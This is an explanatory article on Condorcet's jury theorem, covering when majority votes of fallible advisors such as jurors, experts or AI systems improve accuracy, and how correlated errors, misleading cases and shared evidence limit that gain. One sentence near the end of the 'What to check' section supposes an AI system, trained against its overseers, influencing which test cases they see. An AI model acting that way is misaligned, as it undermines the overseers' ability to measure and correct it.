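# Condorcet's Jury Theorem and When Pooling Fallible Advisors Improves Accuracy

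## The theorem, its proof and its assumptions

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every member is right more often than wrong, and members err independently, then the majority is right more often than a single member. The majority's reliability rises toward certainty as the group grows. Political philosophers use the theorem in arguments for democracy, and economists and computer scientists use it too. Anyone who relies on fallible advice, whether from doctors, jurors or AI systems, can use it to work out how much a second and third opinion would improve accuracy.

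The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part in it. Laplace and Poisson took up his ideas, and in 1837 Poisson studied the accuracy of criminal juries that decide by majority. The subject was then neglected for more than a century, until Duncan Black revived it in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), although he rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. The name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to date from a 1975 article by the political scientist Bernard Grofman. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) collected results from scattered journals and unpublished notes and put them into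 one notation.

### The model

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a piece of software is safe to release. The fact that makes one answer correct is the *state*. An *advisor* is a person or AI system that gives a verdict on the question, and a *panel* is a set of n advisors. Each advisor has an *accuracy* p (called competence in the jury literature), which is the probability that the advisor's verdict is correct. The panel's verdict is the answer that more than half of its members give, and n is odd, so ties cannot occur.

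Votes are *independent* when knowing whether one advisor is right doesn't change the probability that another is right. The probabilities then multiply, so two advisors who are each right 60 percent of the time are both right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time. Two advisors who have never met can still fail to be independent if they read the same misleading document, because it makes them more likely to be wrong together.

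With three advisors the majority is correct in two situations. All three may be right, with probability p³. Or exactly two may be right, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). The sum is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If three independent advisors are each right with probability p = 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.648. Over a thousand questions, a lone advisor would get about 400 wrong and the panel about 352, which is a modest improvement for three times as many advisors.

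For a panel of any odd size, the same reasoning adds up the probabilities of every result in which at least (n + 1)/2 advisors are right. Write C(n, h) for the number of ways of picking h advisors out of n. Then the panel's accuracy is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

The formula gives these values for the probability that the majority is correct:

| Accuracy of each advisor | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 9 | n = 25 | n = 101 |
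|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.844 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.733 | 0.846 | 0.979 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 0.983 | > 0.999 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.980 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |

A small panel can be very reliable if its advisors are good. Grofman and colleagues point out that when each voter is right with probability 0.8, a majority vote among thirteen has an accuracy above 0.99. Weaker advisors need a much larger panel. With twenty-five advisors at 0.55, the majority's accuracy is 0.694, slightly worse than that of a single advisor at 0.7. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore compare the price of more advisors with the price of better ones.

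### Why two more votes help

The theorem as stated in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) has three parts: adding two voters never lowers the accuracy of an odd-sized group, such a group is at least as accurate as one voter, and its accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. The first part is harder to prove. Grofman and colleagues printed a formula for the effect of two added voters but left out the proof to save space, and Dietrich and Spiekermann remark in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that a proof is hard to find. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a short proof based on when the two added voters can change the result.

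Suppose the panel has n = 2m + 1 members, so that a correct majority needs at least m + 1 correct votes. Adding two advisors can change the panel's decision only if the original margin was a single vote, because two votes cannot overturn a margin of three or more.

They rescue the panel when exactly m of the original members were right, one short of a majority, and both newcomers are right. The probability of this is

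C(2m + 1, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(m + 1) · p².

They ruin a correct verdict when exactly m + 1 of the original members were right and both newcomers are wrong:

C(2m + 1, m + 1) · p^(m + 1) · (1 − p)^m · (1 − p)².

The two counting terms are equal, because choosing which m members are right out of 2m + 1 leaves m + 1 who are wrong. Subtracting the chance of ruin from the chance of rescue therefore gives the gain from two extra votes:

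P(n + 2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) · C(2m + 1, m + 1) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is positive exactly when p is above one half, and every other factor on the right is positive, so above one half the majority's accuracy grows with each added pair of advisors. At p = 0.6, going from one advisor to three adds 0.048, going from three to five adds about 0.035, and going from 23 to 25 adds about 0.010. Adding the successive gains to p reproduces the whole table, and Grofman and colleagues list this sum as an alternative formula for the theorem.

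The formula also shows how the benefit of a small panel depends on p. Going from one advisor to three adds (2p − 1) · p(1 − p) to accuracy. This gain is zero at p = 0.5, where the votes are coin tosses, and at p = 1, where a single advisor is always right. It is largest near p = 0.79, at a little under ten percentage points. Three advisors at 0.8 make roughly half as many mistakes as one.

### The limit, and the reversal below one half

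Convergence follows from the law of large numbers, which says that the proportion of heads in many tosses of a coin settles near the coin's probability of heads. Each vote is like a toss that comes up "correct" with probability p. As n grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, and since p is above one half, the probability that the share is one half or less approaches zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can fall far from its expected value, gives a rough upper bound of p(1 − p) / [n(p − ½)²] on the probability of a wrong majority. At p = 0.6 the bound is 24/n. For 101 advisors that is 0.24, while the true probability is only 0.021, so panels converge much faster than this simple bound implies.

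When p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative, so each added pair of advisors makes the panel less accurate, and its accuracy tends to zero as it grows. If each advisor has an accuracy of 0.4, the panel is right with probability 0.352 at n = 3, 0.267 at n = 9 and 0.021 at n = 101. Each of these is one minus the corresponding value in the row for 0.6. When p is exactly one half, the panel's size does not affect its accuracy.

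A panel's votes alone do not show whether its average accuracy is above or below one half. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, considers a large electorate that splits 60 to 40. If the theorem's other conditions hold, average accuracy must be either 0.60, with the majority right, or 0.40, with the majority wrong, and the count fits both equally well. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that systematic error is unstable, because voters who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse all their judgments. But discovering this requires cases with known answers.

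### More than two answers

When a question has more than two candidate answers, an advisor can be right less than half the time and still be useful. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. They kept the independence assumption but replaced p > ½ with the weaker condition that each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Under these conditions, the correct answer is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

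Their proof that the correct answer is the most likely winner pairs each tally in which a given wrong answer wins with the tally produced by swapping that answer's vote count with the correct answer's. The correct answer wins in the new tally, which is more probable than the old one because it gives the larger number of votes to the answer that voters are more likely to choose. The limit again follows from the law of large numbers.

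Suppose voters choose the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. In a large group, the vote shares settle near 40, 30 and 30 percent, so the correct answer wins by plurality, although it almost never has an outright majority. List and Goodin calculate that with 51 voters the correct answer is the sole winner with probability 0.666. They count a tie as a failure, which matters for small panels. Three such advisors produce a sole correct winner with probability 0.352, less than one advisor's 0.4. They split three ways with probability 0.216, and breaking that tie at random raises the panel's accuracy to 0.424. Dietrich and Spiekermann only conjecture that accuracy under plurality voting grows steadily with panel size.

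A group's accuracy depends on how its members' errors are spread across the wrong answers, as well as on how many errors they make. List and Goodin calculate that a group of 51 whose members are each right with probability 0.51 chooses correctly with probability 0.557 when there are two answers, and 0.972 when there are three and the errors divide almost evenly between the two wrong ones. Concentrating the errors on one wrong answer lowers the group's accuracy. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states that, for independent votes, plurality accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows if the correct answer is the most likely vote, and to 0 if some wrong answer is more likely. Advisors who choose the correct one of three answers 40 percent of the time do better than chance, but a large panel of them will almost always fail if 45 percent of their votes go to the same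 wrong answer.

List and Goodin also tested rules that use each voter's full ranking of the answers, and concluded that the choice of rule hardly matters for accuracy. But the difference is noticeable in their 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 example with 51 voters. Plurality's accuracy is 0.666, while the Coombs system, which repeatedly eliminates the answer that the most voters rank last, reaches 0.775. These figures depend on an assumption about how voters form their rankings, and List and Goodin call that assumption illustrative.

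### What the theorem takes for granted

The five assumptions that Grofman and colleagues list for the classical result are independent votes, equal accuracy, simple majority rule, two alternatives of which one is correct, and even prior odds between them. The formula for P(n) doesn't use the even odds, which matter instead for whether simple majority is the best rule available. The model also assumes that p exceeds one half and that each advisor votes *sincerely*, for the answer their own evidence favours.

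The theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. Black attacked this assumption, and careless wording can easily break it. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the British referendum of 2016 as an example. Asking voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union collects preferences, and voters cannot be mistaken about these in the sense the theorem requires. Asking whether membership is better for the United Kingdom seems to ask about a fact. The actual ballot asked what the country "should" do, which can be read either way. The correct answer must also be fixed before the vote and independently of it, because a panel cannot track a truth that its own verdict creates. A panel that must say whether a system is "acceptable", with no agreed standard, has the same problem, and adding reviewers will not fix it.

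Accuracy must exceed one half on the questions the panel actually faces, since an advisor can be good on average and still be usually wrong on a particular kind of case. If all members are equally accurate, a panel that beats the average member also beats the best one, but this need not hold when their accuracies differ. If one advisor has an accuracy of 0.9 and two have 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.792, which is better than the average member's 0.7 but worse than the best member's 0.9. The independence assumption has drawn objections since at least 1971, when the philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes sincere voting, but advisors who all want the panel to be right can sometimes have reason to vote against their own judgment.

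### Growing reliability and infallibility

According to the theorem, larger panels are more reliable than smaller ones, and enormous panels are practically infallible. These two conclusions deserve different degrees of trust. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first, under suitable premises, but want infallibility "taken off the agenda after having haunted the literature for decades". Nobody disputes the proof, and mathematicians have extended the infallibility result to some kinds of dependent votes. The disagreement is about whether real advisors ever satisfy the premises.

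The main reason to doubt that accuracy approaches certainty as a group grows is that the evidence is limited. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in "Jury Theorems", their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that everything that influences the voters, taken together, may fail to settle the question. A court can hear every available witness and still have evidence that fits both guilt and innocence. Another thousand jurors would add interpretations of that evidence but no new evidence, so they could not raise the probability of a correct verdict to certainty. If the shared evidence is misleading, most of the added jurors will be misled. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases, and in it accuracy still grows with group size but levels off below 1.

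They consider one possible exception, in which each new member brings new evidence. Doctors might each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient, or chemists a separate experiment on the same liquid. But even separate tests can share a source of error. Something in the patient's physiology may disturb every test in the same way, or the liquid's acidity may spoil every experiment, and further results would then repeat the same error.

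## Checking that advisors are right on each kind of case

If advisors are usually wrong on one kind of case, a large panel can be unreliable even when their average accuracy is high. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in which half of all cases are easy, with an accuracy of 0.99, and half are difficult, with an accuracy of 0.49, for an average of 0.74. On the difficult cases, a small panel is wrong only slightly more often than a single advisor, but a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong. If votes on each case are independent, the probability of being right across all cases is 0.71 for a panel of 101 and 0.51 for a panel of 10,001. Applying the formula from the previous section to the average accuracy of 0.74 would give a probability above 0.999 for both panels.

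### Common causes

The formula fails here because votes are not independent when cases vary in difficulty. If one advisor is wrong, the case is more likely to be difficult, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. Their votes are still correlated. They read the same public figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also have learned the same theoretical assumptions, and a false one would mislead them all. Even the weather could spoil many forecasts on the same day by giving people headaches. A *common cause* is any factor that influences two or more votes. Secret ballots and separate rooms prevent one vote from influencing another, but they don't remove common causes.

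Votes can also be correlated through the state, meaning which answer is correct. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, a juror who is right is more likely to be looking at a guilty defendant, so the other jurors are more likely to be right too. Many versions of the jury theorem deal with this by requiring votes to be independent only given the state, but that doesn't remove the correlation from shared evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, imagines an observer who knows the correct answer and sees 99 of the first 100 voters choose the wrong one. Something about the case is probably misleading, so the observer should expect the next voter to be wrong too.

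The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things don't influence each other, any correlation between them comes from common causes and disappears once those causes are fixed. A sore throat and a fever often occur together because flu causes both, but among people who all have flu, those with a sore throat are no more likely to have a fever. Similarly, once we fix the figures, theories and weather that the economists share, knowing that one economist erred doesn't help predict whether another did. What still varies is private, such as how well each of them slept, and a majority vote can average out only this private variation.

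### Dietrich's dilemma

The theorem assumes that each judge's accuracy exceeds one half and that the judges' votes are independent, and both assumptions must hold for the same kind of probability. Dietrich points out that a tempting defense of them uses two different kinds, though he accepts each argument on its own. The argument for accuracy averages over many trials, since judges sometimes face misleading evidence but are right in most trials. The argument for independence considers a single trial with its evidence and discussion fixed, so that nothing is left to correlate the secret votes.

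Dietrich and Spiekermann compare three choices of what to fix:

| What is fixed | Are independent votes plausible? | Is accuracy above one half plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes, if advisors are about equally good |
| The state only | No | Yes, if advisors are about equally good |
| The state and all common causes | Yes | No, because some cases are misleading |

They illustrate the last row with an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security camera recording. Jurors will rarely be right in cases like that, and those who are may simply not have paid attention to the recording.

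Examining the case beforehand doesn't solve the problem. When the evidence of guilt is strong, an observer can predict that nearly every judge will vote to convict, but can't tell from the evidence or the vote count whether they are right. Someone who sets up a panel doesn't know which cases will arise, so they have to average over them and accept that the votes will be correlated.

### A theorem that allows for misleading cases

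Dietrich and Spiekermann's answer is the *competence-sensitive jury theorem*. It assumes that votes are independent given the common causes, and that all advisors have the same accuracy p on any given case, although p varies between cases. A case is truth-conducive if p > 1/2, neutral if p = 1/2, and misleading if p < 1/2.

The theorem also requires a *tendency to competence*: for every positive ε, an accuracy of ½ + ε must be at least as common as an accuracy of ½ − ε. Cases at 0.7 must be at least as common as cases at 0.3, cases at 0.9 at least as common as cases at 0.1, and so on. Under these conditions the majority's accuracy, averaged over cases, never falls as an odd-sized panel grows, and it tends to

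Pr(p > ½) + ½ · Pr(p = ½).

A very large panel gets nearly all truth-conducive cases right, nearly all misleading cases wrong, and about half of neutral cases right. As the panel grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the probability of a truth-conducive case plus half the probability of a neutral one.

The formula for two added votes shows why accuracy doesn't fall on the way to this limit. Replacing p by 1 − p changes the sign of the gain but not its size. The extra votes therefore lower accuracy on a case with p = 0.3 by exactly as much as they raise it on a case with p = 0.7. If cases at 0.7 are at least as common as cases at 0.3, the total gain is at least as large as the total loss.

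The table applies the theorem's formula to two mixtures of cases. Only the first satisfies the tendency to competence.

| Panel size | 80% of cases at 0.7, 20% at 0.3 | 55% of cases at 0.95, 45% at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.6575 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| 9 | 0.741 | 0.594 |
| 25 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.550 |

In the first mixture, pooling raises accuracy, but never above 0.80. Three independent advisors with an accuracy of 0.62 would reach 0.677, so at that size the misleading cases reduce accuracy only a little. With 101 advisors they reduce it much more, because independent votes would reach about 0.99.

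In the second mixture, adding advisors lowers accuracy, even though most cases are truth-conducive and a single advisor is more accurate than in the first. On the easy cases, a single advisor is right 95 percent of the time, so going from one advisor to three raises accuracy by only 0.043. On the misleading cases, it lowers accuracy by 0.084. Weighted by how common each kind of case is, the gain is 0.024 and the loss is 0.038. The condition fails because there are no cases at 0.7 to offset those at 0.3. A designer who knew only the averages would prefer the second group of advisors and would then lower their accuracy by adding more.

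Dietrich and Spiekermann consider the tendency to competence plausible for good experts, who find most problems easy. But whether it holds also depends on which cases reach the panel. A panel that receives only cases others failed to settle may see far more misleading ones.

The theorem also shows a benefit of training that the classical result obscures. Training can raise the limit on the majority's accuracy, while adding advisors cannot. If better training made advisors more likely to be right than wrong on half of the misleading cases in the first mixture, the limit would rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

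### New readers and new evidence

The most important common cause is often shared evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) contrast jurors who each bring separate evidence with jurors who all interpret the same evidence, as in a courtroom.

For jurors who share their evidence, they introduce an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as possible. Even this observer can be wrong, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Let q be the probability that the evidence leads the ideal observer to the truth, and r the probability that a juror's vote agrees with the ideal observer's. In the simplest version of the model, r is the same for every juror and every body of evidence. If R(n) is the probability that the majority of n jurors agrees with the ideal observer,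 the majority is correct with probability

q · R(n) + (1 − q) · [1 − R(n)].

The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it, so the jury is right by luck. If r is above one half, R(n) tends to 1 as the jury grows, and the jury's accuracy therefore tends to q.

Suppose q is 0.9 and r is 0.8. One juror is right with probability 0.74. If jurors read the same evidence, a majority of three is right with probability 0.817 and a majority of 25 with probability 0.900, beyond which adding jurors barely helps. If each of the 25 read separate evidence of the same quality, with independent errors, the majority would be right with probability 0.995. With three jurors, separate evidence raises the probability only from 0.817 to 0.832. Once a panel has several competent readers, another test is likely to improve accuracy more than another reader would, provided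 the test doesn't share the earlier tests' sources of error.

Agreement among readers of the same evidence is also weaker proof than it seems. If q is 0.9 for both guilty and innocent defendants, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury makes guilt only 90 percent probable. If a court requires 95 percent, adding more jurors cannot meet that standard. Dietrich and List prove more generally that, depending on the threshold for reasonable doubt, even a unanimous verdict may fall short, however large the jury.

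### Very specific propositions and disputed questions

Some propositions are so specific that advisors rarely accept them even when they are true. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a forecast that global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The evidence may fit nearby figures about as well, so a panel that must say yes or no will tend to say no. Its members' accuracy is then below one half when the proposition is true and close to 1 when it is false. The philosopher David Estlund objected to the jury theorem on similar grounds. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that overall accuracy can stay high because very specific propositions are seldom true.

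High overall accuracy does not ensure that advisors will detect the rare cases in which a proposition is true. Suppose a proposition is true in 2 percent of cases, and each advisor accepts it 20 percent of the time when it is true and rejects it 99 percent of the time when it is false. If advisors' votes are independent once we fix whether the proposition is true, replacing one advisor with a majority vote of 25 raises overall accuracy from 0.974 to 0.980. But the probability of recognising a true proposition falls from one in five to less than one in a thousand. The problem is smaller when the options are similarly broad. For example, a climate panel could say whether the rise will be above or below a figure near the middle of the plausible range.

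The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before the vote, and critics argue that moral and political questions often have none. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that a society's existing standards can supply the answer if they determine what is right, so it need not rest on a moral fact independent of human beings. There can also be a fact about what most people prefer, which a voter can get wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann concede that some questions of taste may have no correct answer.

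Dietrich also considers calling a verdict correct when the available evidence justifies it. Acquittal is then correct if the proof is insufficient, even if the defendant committed the crime. The panel's evidence can settle which verdict is correct in this sense, but "99 percent reliable" then means that 99 percent of verdicts are justified, and even a panel whose verdicts are always justified can acquit guilty people.

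### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes most advisors are wrong and a minority is right. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably help, because the mistaken majority may be just as confident as the minority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose that each person answer the question and also predict what percentage of people will give each answer. Their rule averages the predictions and selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

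Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they know it as a large historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule selects "no", which is correct.

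A model in the paper shows why predictions contain information that confidence does not. Suppose two thirds of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 20 out of 21 would if it were. Everyone knows these figures and starts with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of yes. By Bayes' rule, yes voters are then two-thirds confident in their answer and predict 86 percent yes votes, while no voters are five-sixths confident in theirs and predict 71 percent. The average prediction is 81 percent, but only 67 percent vote yes, so "no" wins because it is more popular than predicted.

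The paper constructs a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with identical votes and confidence levels. In this case the average prediction is only 42 percent, and the correct answer is yes. No rule based on votes and confidence alone can get both cases right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48 percent fewer on state capitals and 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 items for which they recorded confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. On the art prices, majority voting magnified the voters' individual bias. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the professionals' majority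 vote did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by selecting the higher price once about a quarter of the votes supported it.

These gains come partly from questions that majorities were likely to get wrong. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, and the general-knowledge set was balanced so that pilot majorities had been wrong on about half the questions. A panel that sees fewer misleading cases makes fewer errors for the rule to correct, and the rule may overturn some correct majorities.

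The theoretical guarantee assumes an unlimited number of ideal respondents who know how people would vote under each possible answer. If advisors cannot predict one another's votes and guess an even split, the rule's answer moves toward the majority's. An advisor can also manipulate the rule by dishonestly predicting too few votes for a favoured answer, although paying advisors for honest answers and accurate predictions can discourage this. The rule selects the answer that best fits the advisors' evidence, so it fails when that evidence is misleading.

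### What to check

Before adding advisors, a designer should sort past cases with known answers by kind and compute each advisor's accuracy on each kind. The kinds must be defined by features visible before the answer is known, so the designer can use "cases that rest on a single witness" but not "cases with a lying witness". If advisors are right only 30 percent of the time on one kind, the designer can send those cases to other advisors, pay for new evidence, or reverse the verdicts. In the second mixture above, reversing the panel's verdict on the misleading kind would raise the accuracy of three advisors from 0.643 to 0.899. However, reversal is dangerous if the cases change and the advisors are no longer usually wrong.

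Accuracy also needs checking on each kind of case. For a panel that reviews software, this means recording separately how often each advisor approves safe releases and how often each blocks unsafe ones. If nearly all releases are safe, overall accuracy barely reflects how often advisors block the unsafe ones. If they do so less than half the time, a majority vote will catch even fewer unsafe releases than a single advisor would.

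Small groups of test cases give weak evidence. An advisor who tosses a coin will get at least 12 out of 20 cases right about a quarter of the time, so a record of 12 out of 20 doesn't establish that an advisor is better than chance on that kind of case. A record of 15 is stronger evidence, because a coin tosser will do at least that well only about 2 percent of the time. The test cases must also resemble those the panel will face, which is hard to ensure when an AI system trained against its overseers influences which cases the overseers see. Even careful sorting of cases will miss some common causes of error, and these show up in the records as advisors being wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

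## Measuring how often advisors err together

To find out how often two advisors err together, a designer gives both of them the same cases with known answers and counts four outcomes. Suppose advisors A and B each err on 200 of 1,000 cases, and both err on 100 of them:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

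If their errors were independent, they would both err on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases, or 40. The *error correlation*, phi, measures the excess over this figure. It is the ordinary correlation between the two advisors' error records, with each case scored 1 for wrong and 0 for right. If e_A and e_B are the two error rates, then

phi = (share of cases where both err − e_A · e_B) / √[e_A(1 − e_A) · e_B(1 − e_B)].

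In the example, phi is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. When two advisors have equal error rates, phi is the difference between B's error rate on the cases A gets wrong and B's error rate on the cases A gets right. Here those rates are one half and one eighth, which differ by 0.375.

Phi is 0 if errors are independent, 1 if the advisors err on exactly the same cases, and negative if they err together less often than independence predicts. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect phi to be positive in most panels because of common causes. If the error rates differ, phi cannot reach 1. For advisors who err on 10 and 20 percent of cases, the maximum is about 0.67, which occurs when the weaker advisor errs on every case the better one gets wrong. A phi well below 1 can therefore still mean that the weaker advisor never catches the better one's mistakes.

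Measuring how often accurate advisors err together takes many test cases, because their shared errors are rare. If two advisors each err on 5 of 100 cases, the phi coefficient for their errors is −0.05 with no shared error, 0.16 with one and 0.37 with two, so a single case can change whether the pair looks independent.

### The effective number of votes

Correlated votes contain less information than the same number of independent ones. To calculate how much less, score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If every advisor has accuracy p, each score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of advisors. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and each contributes phi · p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average vote:

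p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)phi] / n.

The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)phi].

If phi differs from pair to pair, the same formula works with the average phi. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/phi and never exceeds it.

| phi | n = 3 | n = 9 | n = 25 | n = 101 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
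| 0.05 | 2.73 | 6.43 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.35 | 9.18 | 10 |
| 0.375 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.67 |

At a phi of 0.375, nine advisors are equivalent to 2.25 independent votes, and adding 92 more raises that by only 0.37. Replacing some of the original nine with advisors who make different mistakes would usually help more.

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, so it is the right measure when a panel averages numerical estimates, such as probabilities or prices. But a majority verdict depends only on whether more than half of the votes are correct, and two panels whose average votes vary equally can differ greatly in how often that happens.

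### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the majority's accuracy

Take three advisors who each err on 200 of 1,000 cases, and suppose every pair errs together on 100. Every pair then has the error table above, with a phi of 0.375, and the panel has 1.71 effective votes. But the pairwise tables leave open how often all three err together:

| All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | All right | Majority right |
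|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 600 | 90% |
| 80 | 60 | 240 | 620 | 86% |
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 70% |

One advisor alone is right 80 percent of the time, and a majority of three independent advisors with that accuracy would be right 89.6 percent of the time. In the top row, the majority does slightly better than under independence, although every pair is positively correlated. The shared errors all fall on the same 100 cases, which the panel gets wrong, and the other two advisors outvote every remaining error. In the bottom row, whenever one advisor errs, exactly one other errs too, so every error wins a majority and the panel is much less accurate than a single member.

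The majority's error rate follows from counting. Add up the shares of cases on which each of the three pairs errs together. This sum counts a case once if exactly two advisors err, but three times if all three do, so twice the share of triple errors must come off. When all pairs err together equally often,

majority error = 3 × (share where a given pair errs) − 2 × (share where all three err).

The middle row gives 3 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.14. These pairwise tables allow anywhere from 0 to 100 triple errors, so the top and bottom rows are the extremes.

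A designer should therefore record both phi and the number of advisors who were wrong on each case. If a panel has already voted on the test cases, the designer can count how often the majority was right instead of estimating its accuracy from correlations.

### Models of correlated votes

To predict the accuracy of a panel larger than the one tested, a designer has to assume something about how errors spread through the group. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling Dependence in Simple and Indirect Majority Systems*, analysed a panel with an opinion leader. We can picture each follower copying the leader's vote with probability r and otherwise voting on an independent judgment. The leader's vote and the independent judgments all have accuracy p. Followers are then right with probability p + r(1 − p) when the leader is right, and p(1 − r) when the leader is wrong. Phi is r between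 the leader and a follower, and r² between two followers.

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, followers are right 90 percent of the time when the leader is right, but only 40 percent of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority's accuracy, counting the leader's vote, is 0.824 with three members, 0.834 with nine and 0.823 with 25. It then falls toward 0.80, because a very large panel nearly always agrees with its leader. If r is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.375 when p is 0.8, most followers tend to be right even when the leader is wrong, and the panel's accuracy approaches 1 as it grows.

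Krishna Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, derived a limit on the average correlation below which a majority is sure to do at least as well as its average member. When all members have the same accuracy p above one half, his condition amounts to

[1 + (n − 1)phi] / n ≤ [1 − 1/(2p)]².

The left side is one over the effective number of votes. The condition follows from applying a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality to the share of correct votes. At p = 0.8, the limit on phi is 0.03 for nine advisors, 0.10 for 25 and 0.14 for a very large panel. A very large panel with an opinion leader loses its advantage over one advisor at exactly that last limit, since r = 0.375 gives followers a phi of 0.14. But a panel that does not meet Ladha's condition can still do well, as the top row of the three-advisor table shows.

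One member causes all the correlation in an opinion-leader panel, but the urn models in Sven Berg's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem, Dependency among Jurors* (1993) can treat all members alike. For example, an urn might start with four balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each advisor in turn draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another of the same kind. Every advisor is right with probability 0.8, but each error makes further errors more likely. Any two advisors both err with probability 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/15, which gives a phi of 1/6. Three advisors all err with probability 1/15 × 3/7 = 1/35, so by the rule for three advisors, the majority errs with probability 3/15 − 2/35 = 1/7. As the panel grows, its error falls only to 1/16, the probability that the "wrong" balls end up in the majority.

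The one-factor normal model puts a continuous score behind each vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, write advisor i's score as

Z_i = √rho · W + √(1 − rho) · ε_i,

where W and all the ε_i are independent standard normal variables. W is common to all advisors and might represent how misleading the evidence is, while ε_i is private to one advisor. The *latent correlation*, rho, is the correlation between two advisors' scores. An advisor is right when the score is at most Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which has nothing to do with phi, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so each advisor is right with probability p.

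Once W is fixed, the votes are independent, and a very large panel is right if each advisor's accuracy at that value of W exceeds one half. This happens when √rho · W is below Φ⁻¹(p). An infinite majority therefore errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √rho).

This is the model's share of misleading cases, so the formula agrees with the ceiling in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. It gives the following error rates:

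| Accuracy of each advisor | One advisor's error | Infinite majority, rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.3 | rho = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 4.9% | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | < 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

A rho of 0.58 is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between language models from different families. With that rho and an accuracy of 0.8, voting removes only about a third of the errors a single advisor would make, however many advisors vote. Li and Hai also prove that if advisors' errors are correlated in both states, no rule that uses only the votes can reduce the error to zero.

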